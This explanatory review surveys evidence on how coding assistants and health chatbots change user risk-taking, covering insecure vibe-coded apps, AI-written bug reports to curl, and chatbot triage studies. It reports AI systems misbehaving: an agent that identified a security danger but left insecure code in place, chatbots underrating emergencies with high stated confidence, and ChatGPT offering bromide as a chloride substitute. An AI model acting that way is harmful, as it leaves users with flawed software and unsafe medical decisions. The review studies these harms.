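In another experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned some people to do two tasks with the chatbot and others to do them alone. Everyone then chose how to do two more easy tasks. Those who had started with the chatbot used it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. But two tasks give people very little experience, and those who use an assistant every day may learn when it slows them down. A newer assistant built into their other software may also slow them down less.

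Overestimating how much time an assistant saves mainly encourages people to use it more often, and perhaps for a wider range of tasks, whereas overestimating how safe it is gives them a reason to check less. Still, if people misjudge something as visible as time, they will probably find it even harder to correct a false sense of safety, such as a beginner's overconfidence about code.

### An experiment that could settle it

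Villa and colleagues suggest comparing people with no assistant, people with a sham one and people with a working one. Nobody seems to have done this in an everyday setting and measured how much risk people take. A tool that works in the background would suit the experiment much better than a chatbot, because people would notice at once if a chatbot didn't answer.

For example, a software company could test an AI tool that looks for security flaws while programmers write code. It would assign programmers at random to the three groups and count the flaws in the code they submit. Human reviewers would still check all code before release, so that the sham tool didn't put customers at risk. The results in the table are invented.

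| Group | What programmers believe | Submissions with a security flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | Nothing is checking their code | 10% |
| Sham tool | An AI is checking their code | 12% |
| Working tool | An AI is checking their code | 6% |

Here the belief adds 2 percentage points and the real help removes 6, so the belief cancels a third of the benefit. Comparing only the first and last groups would show that the tool was worth having, but not that programmers had become less careful. The belief could also make programmers more careful, because they might feel watched if they think an AI is checking their work. The sham group would then submit fewer flaws than the group with no tool.

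The company would need about 3,800 submissions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 12%, and more if some programmers make many more mistakes than others. It should also run the experiment for months, because programmers may become reassured or suspicious when a sham tool never finds anything. A working tool finds flaws, which reminds programmers that they make mistakes. The sham-tool and working-tool groups may therefore come to hold different beliefs, so the company should regularly ask both what they expect the tool to catch.

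To find out whether high expectations cause people to take more risk, the company would also have to vary those expectations at random. It could tell half of the programmers with each version that the tool catches most flaws and the other half that it catches only a few, then check that they understood. It could also ask everyone beforehand how much they wanted the tool, and test for selection on moral hazard by checking whether the programmers who wanted it most became the least careful with the sham version.

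## Do coding assistants draw beginners into software they cannot check?

Anyone who builds an app with a coding assistant can see whether it works, but seeing whether it is secure takes some training. If assistants lead untrained people to publish software, the number of insecure apps could grow even while each programmer's code gets safer. Good evidence shows that people use assistants to build things they would not otherwise have built, and that many apps written almost entirely by AI have serious flaws. We know much less about who builds these apps and how much harm the apps do.

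### When researchers choose the task

The best-known evidence that assistants make programmers less careful comes from a study of a model that is now several generations old. For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks. They let 33 of them, chosen at random, use an assistant that ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The table shows how many people wrote secure solutions to four of the tasks.

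| Task | Secure with the assistant | Secure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from a permitted folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

Results were mixed on the fifth task, formatting a number in the programming language C. On all five tasks, people with the assistant were on average more confident that their answers were secure. As with sham AI, some of that confidence may have come from believing that an AI was helping.

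The evidence is weaker than the table suggests because the control group had only 14 people. When Perry and colleagues adjusted for people's experience and training and for the number of tasks, the assistant had no statistically significant effect on any single task, and its effect across all five narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056).

If an assistant suggests insecure code, people can produce less secure work even when they check it as carefully as before, so less secure code doesn't prove that they took less care. But on most tasks, the people least able to check the suggestions were also the most likely to copy them. On the database task, people without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's suggestions straight into their code, compared with 7% for those with experience. One participant, who was weak at JavaScript, "trusted the machine to know more than I did".

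Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found that an AI assistant did little harm to security. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, and half of the students got suggestions from a less powerful version of Codex. The students with the assistant had slightly fewer severe bugs per line of code, and the data were just strong enough to rule out a rate more than 10% above the control group's. They also wrote about 13% more code, which a rate per line doesn't account for. They wrote 63% of the bugs in their code themselves.

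These two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Perry and colleagues also found no clear difference in security on their C task. The assistant reduced security most in tasks where a secure answer required knowing about a particular danger, such as a user typing database commands into a name field.

### Newer assistants

More recent assistants may improve security slightly. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) recruited 159 developers through a freelancing site and asked them to build a small website where users could log in and save links. A third used the free version of Google's Gemini, a third the paid version and a third no AI. The researchers checked each working site for five kinds of flaw. On average, the sites passed 1.8 checks without AI, 2.1 with free Gemini and 2.3 with paid Gemini, but these differences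 could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

Gemini helped most with password storage. Of the working sites, 40% of those built without it stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those built with it. But about 95% of sites in both groups let an attacker forge requests from a logged-in user. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, and Gemini did not fully make up for a lack of experience.

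People with no background in security seemed to gain the most from AI. They passed 1.8 checks on average without it and 2.7 with paid Gemini. But each of these groups had only about 20 people, and the researchers had told everyone to pay attention to security. A beginner working alone may not think to mention security to the assistant. In interviews and coding sessions with 15 professional engineers, *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) found that assistants left out security constraints unless someone asked for them.

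An assistant can also increase the number of insecure programs without making code less secure, by helping people finish programs that otherwise wouldn't have worked. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers did security-related tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, a popular coding assistant. They were better at producing working code with Copilot, but nobody wrote a fully secure solution either way. A working but insecure program can leak customers' data, which a program that doesn't run can't do.

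Suppose 100 beginners try to build a booking site. Without help, 10 get one working, and 8 of those sites are insecure. With an assistant, 80 get one working, and 40 of those are insecure. The share of working sites that are insecure falls from 80% to 50%, but the number of insecure sites rises from 8 to 40. Jost and colleagues scored only working solutions, so their comparison would not show that increase.

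None of these experiments can show task expansion, because the researchers chose the tasks. Participants could not turn down a project because it was too risky, or take on a more ambitious one because an assistant encouraged them.

### Work that would not otherwise have happened

The most direct evidence that assistants lead people to take on additional work comes from Anthropic (2025), the company that makes Claude. It surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. They said they used Claude in 59% of their work, which implies that roughly a sixth of all their work would not have been done without it.

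That estimate is rough because staff chose between bands 20 percentage points wide, such as 20–40%, according to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*. If the company used the middle of each band, the true average could be anywhere from 17% to 37%.

The survey question also covered only work that no one would have done without Claude. If an engineer used Claude to build a web page that a specialist would otherwise have built, the answer would not include it, even though this is task expansion for the engineer. Such cases also matter for safety, because a less qualified person has taken over the job. Staff did report working outside their expertise, including on databases that one of them would previously have been "scared to touch". A security engineer described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

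But these are professionals with expert colleagues, and more than half said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work to Claude. Some of the additional work, such as writing tests and documentation, probably made their software safer. The survey is therefore good evidence of task expansion, but it provides little evidence about beginners.

Managers who rarely write code are a closer comparison. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. When managers started using AI, they submitted about 86% more code changes, compared with 27% to 42% more for engineers at various levels. The researchers think AI let managers who had written little code contribute more. The comparison included only 42 managers, many of whom may once have been engineers.

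Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, a summary of research on about 160,000 developers, reports that less experienced programmers used AI the most, while experienced ones got the productivity gains. Selection would probably be advantageous if experienced programmers were the keenest users instead. At the company He and colleagues studied, the early adopters had already been much more productive than their colleagues, so we can't assume that either pattern holds everywhere. Neither comparison includes people who had never programmed.

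Using an assistant may also stop beginners from learning how to check its work. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which developers learned an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who used AI were not significantly more productive, and they scored 17% lower on a later test of understanding, reading and debugging code. People who asked the AI to explain concepts, or adapted its suggestions by hand, still learned. Beginners who only want a working product, such as a shop owner who needs a booking site, have little reason to do either.

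### Apps built by prompting

Many people now build apps by "vibe coding", which means describing what they want and letting an AI write almost all the code. Lovable, a vibe-coding service, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new apps a day in early 2026 (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*). Many of these users presumably couldn't have built an app by hand, so AI is very likely leading beginners to take on new kinds of tasks. However, the figures don't show how many users are beginners or what they would otherwise have done.

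Deng and colleagues tested how secure such apps are. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects with traces of Lovable or of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They kept the 9,041 apps in which AI had written the first version and at least 90% of the code. Of these, 984 were live web apps, and the researchers picked 200 of them at random. AI agents then looked for flaws, and two researchers checked each flaw by hand.

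Of the 200 apps, 182 (91%) had at least one exploitable vulnerability. Two thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. In 64% of the apps, people could access data or functions that should have been off limits to them. One app, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large amount of customer information.

More than half of the vulnerabilities broke security rules that the user's request had not mentioned, such as never storing passwords as plain text. Fewer than 1% came from a recorded instruction to do something insecure. We would expect this if users don't know which protections to ask for and the AI doesn't add them unasked.

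But the researchers didn't know who had built the apps, and an experienced programmer can also let AI write 90% of the code. The sample included only public projects with some documentation and at least 10 saved changes, so it probably leaves out many quick experiments. We therefore can't apply the 91% to Lovable's 100,000 apps a day.

There was also no comparison group of apps written by people. Ordinary programmers publish a lot of insecure software too. Perry and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 95% of Android apps had vulnerabilities because their developers misused cryptographic tools. The two figures measure different things, but given the Android result, 91% is not proof that AI does worse than people. Vulnerabilities also do not always cause harm, since attackers may never exploit them.

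The added risk also depends on what the builder would otherwise have done. If the shop owner would have paid a cheap developer for an equally insecure site, the assistant has saved him money without adding risk.

### Asking for secure code

Deng and colleagues also tested whether newer models would repeat the mistakes. For 70 of the vulnerabilities, they restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared and asked an AI agent for the same feature. They ran each task three times in each of eight set-ups, six of which appear in the table.

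| Model and request | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, short request | 26% |
| Same, adding that the code should be ready for production | 11% |
| Same, with a reusable set of security instructions | 12% |
| Same, with detailed technical instructions | 46% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (a weaker model), short request | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (a stronger model), short request | 26% |

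Asking for production-ready code worked about as well as the special security instructions, and it takes no expertise. Detailed technical instructions made the results much worse, apparently because the agent followed them too literally. So a beginner may get safer code by explaining that real customers will use the site than by trying to write like a professional. The tests also give little reason to expect stronger models to solve the problem by themselves, because Sol, the stronger model, did no better than Terra.

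The results don't show that Terra avoids three quarters of the flaws that older models produced, because the researchers picked tasks that had gone wrong once, and the older models might also have got many of them right on a second attempt. The same set-up often gave a secure result in one run and an insecure one in the next. The researchers also checked only whether the original flaw came back, so they would have missed any new ones. In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw did come back, the agent had identified the danger but left the insecure code in place.

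AI is also good at finding flaws in finished apps, as the audit of the 200 apps shows. The agents produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. After the researchers merged these and another agent tested whether each flaw was exploitable, 1,287 remained. Human reviewers confirmed 92% of them. The audit took about 39 minutes of computing time per app. A service like Lovable could run a similar check before an app goes live, which would reduce harm per use without requiring the user to understand the code. Attackers can run the same check, so an app whose owner never runs it may become more dangerous as models improve.

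### More code, but how much more harm?

Professional developers can produce much more without a visible drop in quality. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, while the share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly.

The number of reversals still rose. The researchers estimate that at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer produced 1.8 times as much as before, with 1.4 times as many reversals. If each reversal represented one harm, harm per change would have fallen by about a fifth, while total harm would have risen by 40%. The 80% increase in output could easily be worth that additional harm.

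But developers can only reverse mistakes that someone notices, and people were looking less closely. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. People therefore took less care, although AI review may have made up for some or all of it. He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but a security flaw can go unnoticed for years, and the team acknowledges that its measures miss defects and incidents.

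The results are reassuring about companies that have experienced engineers and give most changes at least some review, but they are weak evidence about someone who builds and publishes an app alone.

Many additional attempts also never reach users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Developers who had adopted AI autocomplete and both main kinds of coding agent saved 180% more code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but made only 30% more releases. If harm depends on releases, a 23% fall in harm per release would keep total harm constant. If releases had also risen by 180%, the fall would have had to be 64%.

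Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025 in most of the four large app marketplaces they studied, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months had not. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users. An app with no users has no customer data to leak, so the danger has grown less than the number of new apps. Total harm could still increase if people switched from well-tested apps to less secure new ones.

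This evidence is weaker for beginners. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between code and releases to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch, but a beginner can skip the review. Also, 96% of the apps that Deng and colleagues collected were web apps, which people can publish without a marketplace. The shop owner's booking site would not appear in marketplace figures, and it would have users from the first day because the shop already has customers.

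### The people who receive the work

Easier coding also makes more work for reviewers. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review. Changes the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to acceptance.

Reviewers at a company can talk to the colleague who sent them the work, but people who maintain free software have to deal with strangers. Curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay between $500 and $10,000 to people who found security vulnerabilities. AI made it easy to write a plausible report without being able to tell whether the vulnerability was real. In a conference talk covered by the Linux news site LWN, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, suggested that people were sending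 these reports for the money and said "that's why every report is labeled critical".

This is unsurprising given the incentives. A report with a 2% chance of earning $500 earns its sender $10 on average. That may justify ten minutes with an AI, but not a day's work. Checking the report could take a maintainer hours, but it takes none of the sender's time.

LWN describes how Stenberg tried to discourage poor reports. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned some of them, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming helped a little. In January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

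The quality of the reports has since recovered. Stenberg wrote in his blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that curl was confirming about 15% or 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a rate as in 2024, before AI-written reports became a problem. More of the other reports also identified real bugs that were not security problems. Almost every report now involved AI, so AI use no longer helped identify bad ones.

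We can't tell how much of the recovery came from a change in who sends reports. Ending the payments should have deterred people who were only after money, but better models should also have made each report more likely to be right, whoever sent it. In March, the project also changed its reporting platform. Whatever the cause of the recovery, easier reporting did not permanently lower the average quality of reports.

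But the number of reports kept growing. Stenberg put the rate at about double that of 2025, which was more than double that of earlier years, so curl now gets more than 400 reports for every 100 it used to get. If 15% are valid in both cases, confirmed vulnerabilities rise from 15 to at least 60, and other reports from 85 to at least 340.

The additional reports are mostly good for curl's users, since the maintainers can fix a flaw once they know about it. Stenberg (2026) reported in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026* that 18 vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release, up from 13 a week earlier, and that he expected no slowdown. An outside security engineer, probably using OpenAI's models, had also spent a week examining the code and listed 22 issues. By then the maintainers had confirmed one as a vulnerability, and someone still had to review the rest.

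## Do health chatbots draw people into diagnosing and treating themselves?

Unlike coding assistants, health chatbots mostly deal with problems people already have. They can still change whether and how soon people see a clinician, and what people try in the meantime. Surveys suggest that most users consult chatbots alongside doctors, and that a minority skip visits because of what a chatbot told them. There is much less evidence about whether users end up healthier or sicker.

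### Who asks

KFF (2026), an American organisation that researches health policy, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. It found that 32% had asked an AI tool about their health in the past year, while 80% had sought information from a health professional and 68% from a search engine.

Texas 2036, a policy group, reports from the same poll that 40% of uninsured adults had asked AI about their health, compared with 31% of insured adults. The gap appears to come from mental health, where the figures were 30% and 14%. KFF found no difference for physical health.

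Chatbot users may also pay more attention to their health than other people, or have more health problems. A December 2025 survey found that they tracked more health measures and used more health care, according to Particle.news' *One in Three Americans Now Use AI Chatbots for Health*. EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* reports that 59% of users in the same survey had asked about treatments for a condition they knew they had. Chatbots could therefore be attracting people at lower risk or at higher risk. Someone who tracks their blood pressure and goes for check-ups is probably less likely to ignore a warning sign, but a wrong answer can do more harm to someone with a chronic illness.

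OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten American health conversations with ChatGPT happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. But 15 of the day's 24 hours are outside clinic hours, so the share would be 63% if people asked at a steady rate day and night. The figure is therefore weak evidence that people mostly turn to ChatGPT because the doctor's office is closed.

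In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot. Questions about personal symptoms and emotional health made up a larger share of conversations in the evening and at night than in the morning. Some of that rise may only reflect a drop in questions about research and paperwork. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) found that people with more symptoms of depression also use ChatGPT more at night.

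OpenAI also counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from places more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital. Wyoming had the highest share of such messages, at about 4%. OpenAI doesn't say what share of people live in these places, so we can't tell whether they send health messages more often than people elsewhere.

About one in seven Copilot conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone other than the user, such as a child or an ageing parent, so a bad answer can hurt someone who never chose to consult a chatbot.

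### What they would have done otherwise

Whether a chatbot helps or harms these people depends on what they would have done without it, and most surveys provide only hints about that. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, describes a survey of more than 5,500 US adults that West Health and Gallup conducted in late 2025. Among people who had asked AI about health in the past 30 days, 59% had used it for research before seeing a doctor and 56% for research afterwards. In the same group, 14% had used AI because they couldn't pay for a visit and 16% because they couldn't get access to a provider. Among households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% had used it because they couldn't pay, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

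A larger group, 27%, had used AI because they didn't want to pay for a visit, according to EMARKETER's *More consumers turn to AI for health as cost, access issues persist*. Even mediocre advice might help people who can't pay, since they would probably have searched the web or done nothing otherwise. But people who would rather not pay might have gone to the doctor if they had no chatbot to ask, so they could miss out on better care.

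KFF found that 16% of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek care for a physical problem, more than half of the 29% who had asked it about physical health. PBS describes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70-hour weeks and uses chatbots to decide whether an ailment is worth taking time off for.

Chatbots may not have changed these decisions much if people previously made them with a search engine. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a rise in searches for symptoms predicted a fall in outpatient visits for the same problem. Trouble getting care also leads some people to social media. In another KFF poll, 17% of people who got health information from social media gave cost or the lack of a regular provider as a major reason. Among AI users, 19% gave cost as a major reason and 18% gave the lack of a provider or an appointment.

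### Care skipped and care brought forward

In *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, West Health-Gallup asked recent users directly whether AI had led them not to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen", and 14 percent said yes. People may misjudge what they would otherwise have done, but this is still the best evidence that chatbots replace some visits.

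Raynes and Maese estimate that 14% of recent users is about 14 million adults, which would require 100 million recent users. But West Health (2026) estimates that about 66 million adults have used AI for health information, and 14% of that is about 9 million. The 14% figure is therefore safer to use than the 14 million total.

The survey doesn't show how many of the skipped visits were necessary. KFF found that 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health followed up with a clinician. Many of the others may have been asking about something like diet or exercise and had no reason to see one.

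Chatbots can also lead people to get care sooner. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 22% of users said that AI had helped them identify issues earlier. Suppose that 140 of 1,000 users skip a visit, and that 2% of those visits would have caught a serious illness. About three serious illnesses would then be missed. If 220 of the 1,000 notice a problem earlier, only about 1.3% of them would have to get earlier treatment for something equally serious to offset those missed illnesses. Nobody knows the real value of either percentage, so the survey is compatible with a net benefit or a net harm.

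Some people have put off medical care after consulting a chatbot, and others have sought it. OECD's *ChatGPT's Misleading Medical Advice Delays Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) describes Warren Tierney, a 37-year-old Irishman who asked ChatGPT about a sore throat. It told him that cancer was unlikely, and he put off seeing a doctor. Months later, doctors found late-stage cancer of the oesophagus. OpenAI describes a woman in Indonesia who suddenly lost vision, which her family put down to tiredness. Her daughter in San Francisco consulted ChatGPT, which warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. The mother measured her blood pressure, found it was high and went to hospital. OpenAI chose that story to promote its product, and cases like Tierney's are more likely to make the news than uneventful ones, so we can't use either to estimate how common such outcomes are.

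A better study would offer a health chatbot to randomly chosen people and compare their medical records with those of people who were not offered it. It could measure visits, emergency admissions and how far illnesses had progressed by the time doctors diagnosed them. The comparison would include people who tried to treat themselves only because they had the chatbot. A fairly small trial could be enough to detect a change in visits, but late cancer diagnoses are so rare that detecting a change in them would take a very large one.

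### A trial with ten invented patients

Better evidence on how well people judge symptoms with a chatbot's help comes from a trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache on a night out, and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

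The researchers gave 1,298 British adults up to two scenarios each and asked which level of care they would choose and which conditions they had considered. Participants could ask a randomly assigned model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) as many questions as they liked. A control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the scenarios straight to the models, the output included a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models, and did about as well on the level of care. People in all the groups tended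 to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. When they didn't, it was often because people had not given them enough information. Many people also left the relevant condition out of their final answer even though the model had mentioned it. These omissions lowered the share of final answers that included a relevant condition by more than 30 percentage points, slightly more than the models' failures to mention one did.

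People struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions people put in their final answers, 39% were relevant, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

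### Simulated patients

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often use another AI model to simulate the user. Bean and colleagues tried this with the same scenarios and got much better results than they had with real people.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated people using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
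| Real people using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The simulated patients also varied too little. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario ten times, and in 26 of the combinations the simulated patients chose the right level of care in all ten runs or in none. How difficult a scenario was for simulated patients was only weakly related to how difficult it was for real people, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. A deployer that relied on simulated patients could therefore overestimate how well its users would do and work on the wrong problems.

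### What the trial leaves out

Like the coding experiments, the trial can't show task expansion, because the researchers chose the tasks. They also chose who got a chatbot, so the trial can't show selection either. It measures only how well people do once they are diagnosing themselves.

The control group mostly searched the web or relied on what they knew, so the result is most relevant to people who would otherwise do the same. It suggests that these three chatbots would not have helped them choose the right level of care. The study didn't compare chatbots with doctors, which is the relevant comparison for the 14% who skipped a visit. The participants also weren't ill or frightened. Real patients might describe their symptoms more carefully because more is at stake, or less carefully because they are panicking.

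Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models were already old when the trial appeared. Newer models may ask better questions and explain their answers more clearly, but nobody appears to have repeated the trial with the models people use now.

### Letting the chatbot ask the questions

A larger study suggests that the first of the two failures is fixable. Breda and other Google researchers had 13,917 Fitbit app users describe their own symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving their final list of possible diagnoses, and were about 28% more accurate on average.

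Clinicians also read 517 of the conversations and made their own lists. The chatbot's top five were more likely than the clinicians' lists to include the diagnosis the person had received from a healthcare provider (odds ratio 2.56). But the clinicians could not ask their own questions or examine anyone, so this doesn't show that the chatbot is better than a visit to the doctor.

A list of five diagnoses also leaves the user to decide which to take seriously, the task Bean and colleagues' participants did worst at. The accuracy figures come only from the 1,228 people who reported a clinician's diagnosis, so we can't tell how accurate the chatbot was for people who stayed at home.

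Chatbots may be safer when they help people prepare for an appointment, because a clinician can then correct any mistakes. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health app. The trial compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions designed to prepare people for a visit. People who used the specialised versions were more likely to say they felt prepared and knew what to ask. But they answered the survey straight after the conversation, so we don't know whether their appointments went better.

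### Can chatbots recognise an emergency?

Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the first independent test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Researchers tested it on 60 scenarios, each in 16 versions. It rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). But DHInsights (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health also sent about 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor. A chatbot that makes both mistakes could increase total visits while keeping some of the sickest people at home.

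The 52% figure is much less solid than it sounds. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that it comes from only four scenarios, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. They gave the basic version of each scenario to six models that were current in early 2026. The models underrated 17% of the emergencies when the original instructions required them to choose one of four letters, and 50% when they received a patient-style message and could answer in their own words.

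All of the free-text answers that counted as failures recommended same-day care, when the correct answer was to go to the emergency department immediately. Many answers also told the patient to check for something that would make the case more urgent. In a real conversation, the patient could reply with the result, but a single-message test ends before that.

In an earlier part of the study, which used a different asthma scenario, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. So we shouldn't treat any of these percentages as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies.

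More worryingly, ChatGPT Health's advice in the test became much less urgent when the scenario played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7). People who want to avoid the doctor may play down their symptoms too. If so, a chatbot is most likely to reassure those already inclined to wait too long.

The chatbot's stated confidence doesn't help anyone spot such mistakes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots underrated an emergency 23 times and reported high confidence every time. These tests also used written scenarios that included the important facts, which real users often leave out.

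Chatbots can still limit the harm by telling people to consult a professional, though how often they do so varies widely by model. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) compared 855 answers to mental-health questions from each of 26 models. The share that recommended a professional ranged from 64% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 98% for Grok 4.3. Among newer models, it was 79% for Claude Fable 5 and 91% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A higher share isn't always better, because people may ignore advice that comes with every answer, and the advice does little for someone who can't afford to see a professional.

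### Real conversations

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The histories contained 15,555 health conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Another AI model rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies and judged about one in five conversations to be high-risk. The share was 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms or managing a condition.

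The share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points when the rating model also used what users had revealed about themselves in earlier conversations. Fitness advice often looked safe until the rating model had information about the user's medical conditions. For example, heavy lifting may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone who has had surgery.

The share of high-risk conversations rose with each newer model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, although it fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella conclude that newer models did not make the advice safer. But users chose what to ask, and they may have asked harder and more dangerous questions as the models improved. Such task expansion could raise the share of risky conversations even if each model answered any given question more safely than the last.

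Longer conversations could have the same effect, because the researchers scored each conversation by its least safe reply. If every reply has a 5% chance of being unsafe, a conversation with three replies has a 14% chance of containing an unsafe one, and a conversation with six has a 26% chance. The researchers could separate these explanations by asking old and new models the same questions.

The ratings measure risk rather than actual injury, and most of the volunteers presumably came to no harm. Some may have had no doctor to ask. Clinicians are scarce in many parts of these countries, so people who don't get a flawed answer from a chatbot may get a worse one elsewhere.

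### From diagnosis to treatment

Treating yourself carries an additional danger, because a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a safe treatment. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite an earlier study in which researchers posed as patients with diseases common in poorer countries. ChatGPT suggested unnecessary or harmful medicines in 23 of 27 trials, including 16 in which its diagnosis was correct.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who was not trying to treat an illness. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide that he bought online. Three months later he came to an American emergency department, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He was hallucinating, and he spent three weeks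 in hospital before recovering.

His doctors never saw the conversation. He had read that bromide could replace chloride, but they thought the substitution was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5, an old version, what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that the context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

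This looks like a partial case of task expansion. The man had studied nutrition at college and came up with the experiment himself, so he might have tried something similar without a chatbot. But although he had found plenty of advice on cutting down sodium, he had found none on cutting out chloride, and ChatGPT may have supplied the substitute he needed to go ahead.

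## Do malicious and vulnerable users gather on particular systems?

Most people who publish an insecure app or put off seeing a doctor mean no harm, but some AI users intend it, such as criminals who want an easier way to break into computers. Other users are ordinary people who would not lie themselves but will let a machine lie for them, or people already at risk because they are lonely or suicidal.

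Attackers seem to favour cheap models that nobody can ban them from using, although at least one state-backed group has used a leading commercial model. Experiments show that some ways of delegating to a machine make people much less honest. Loneliness is more common among young people who use AI as a friend, but we can't yet tell how much of this is because lonely young people are more likely to turn to AI for friendship.

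### Where attackers go

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency thought attacks had become cheaper largely because attackers could combine automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anyone can download an open model and run it privately, so its maker can't see what users do with it or cut them off. A reseller passes on access to a model that another company runs, which makes it hard for that company to know who is using it.

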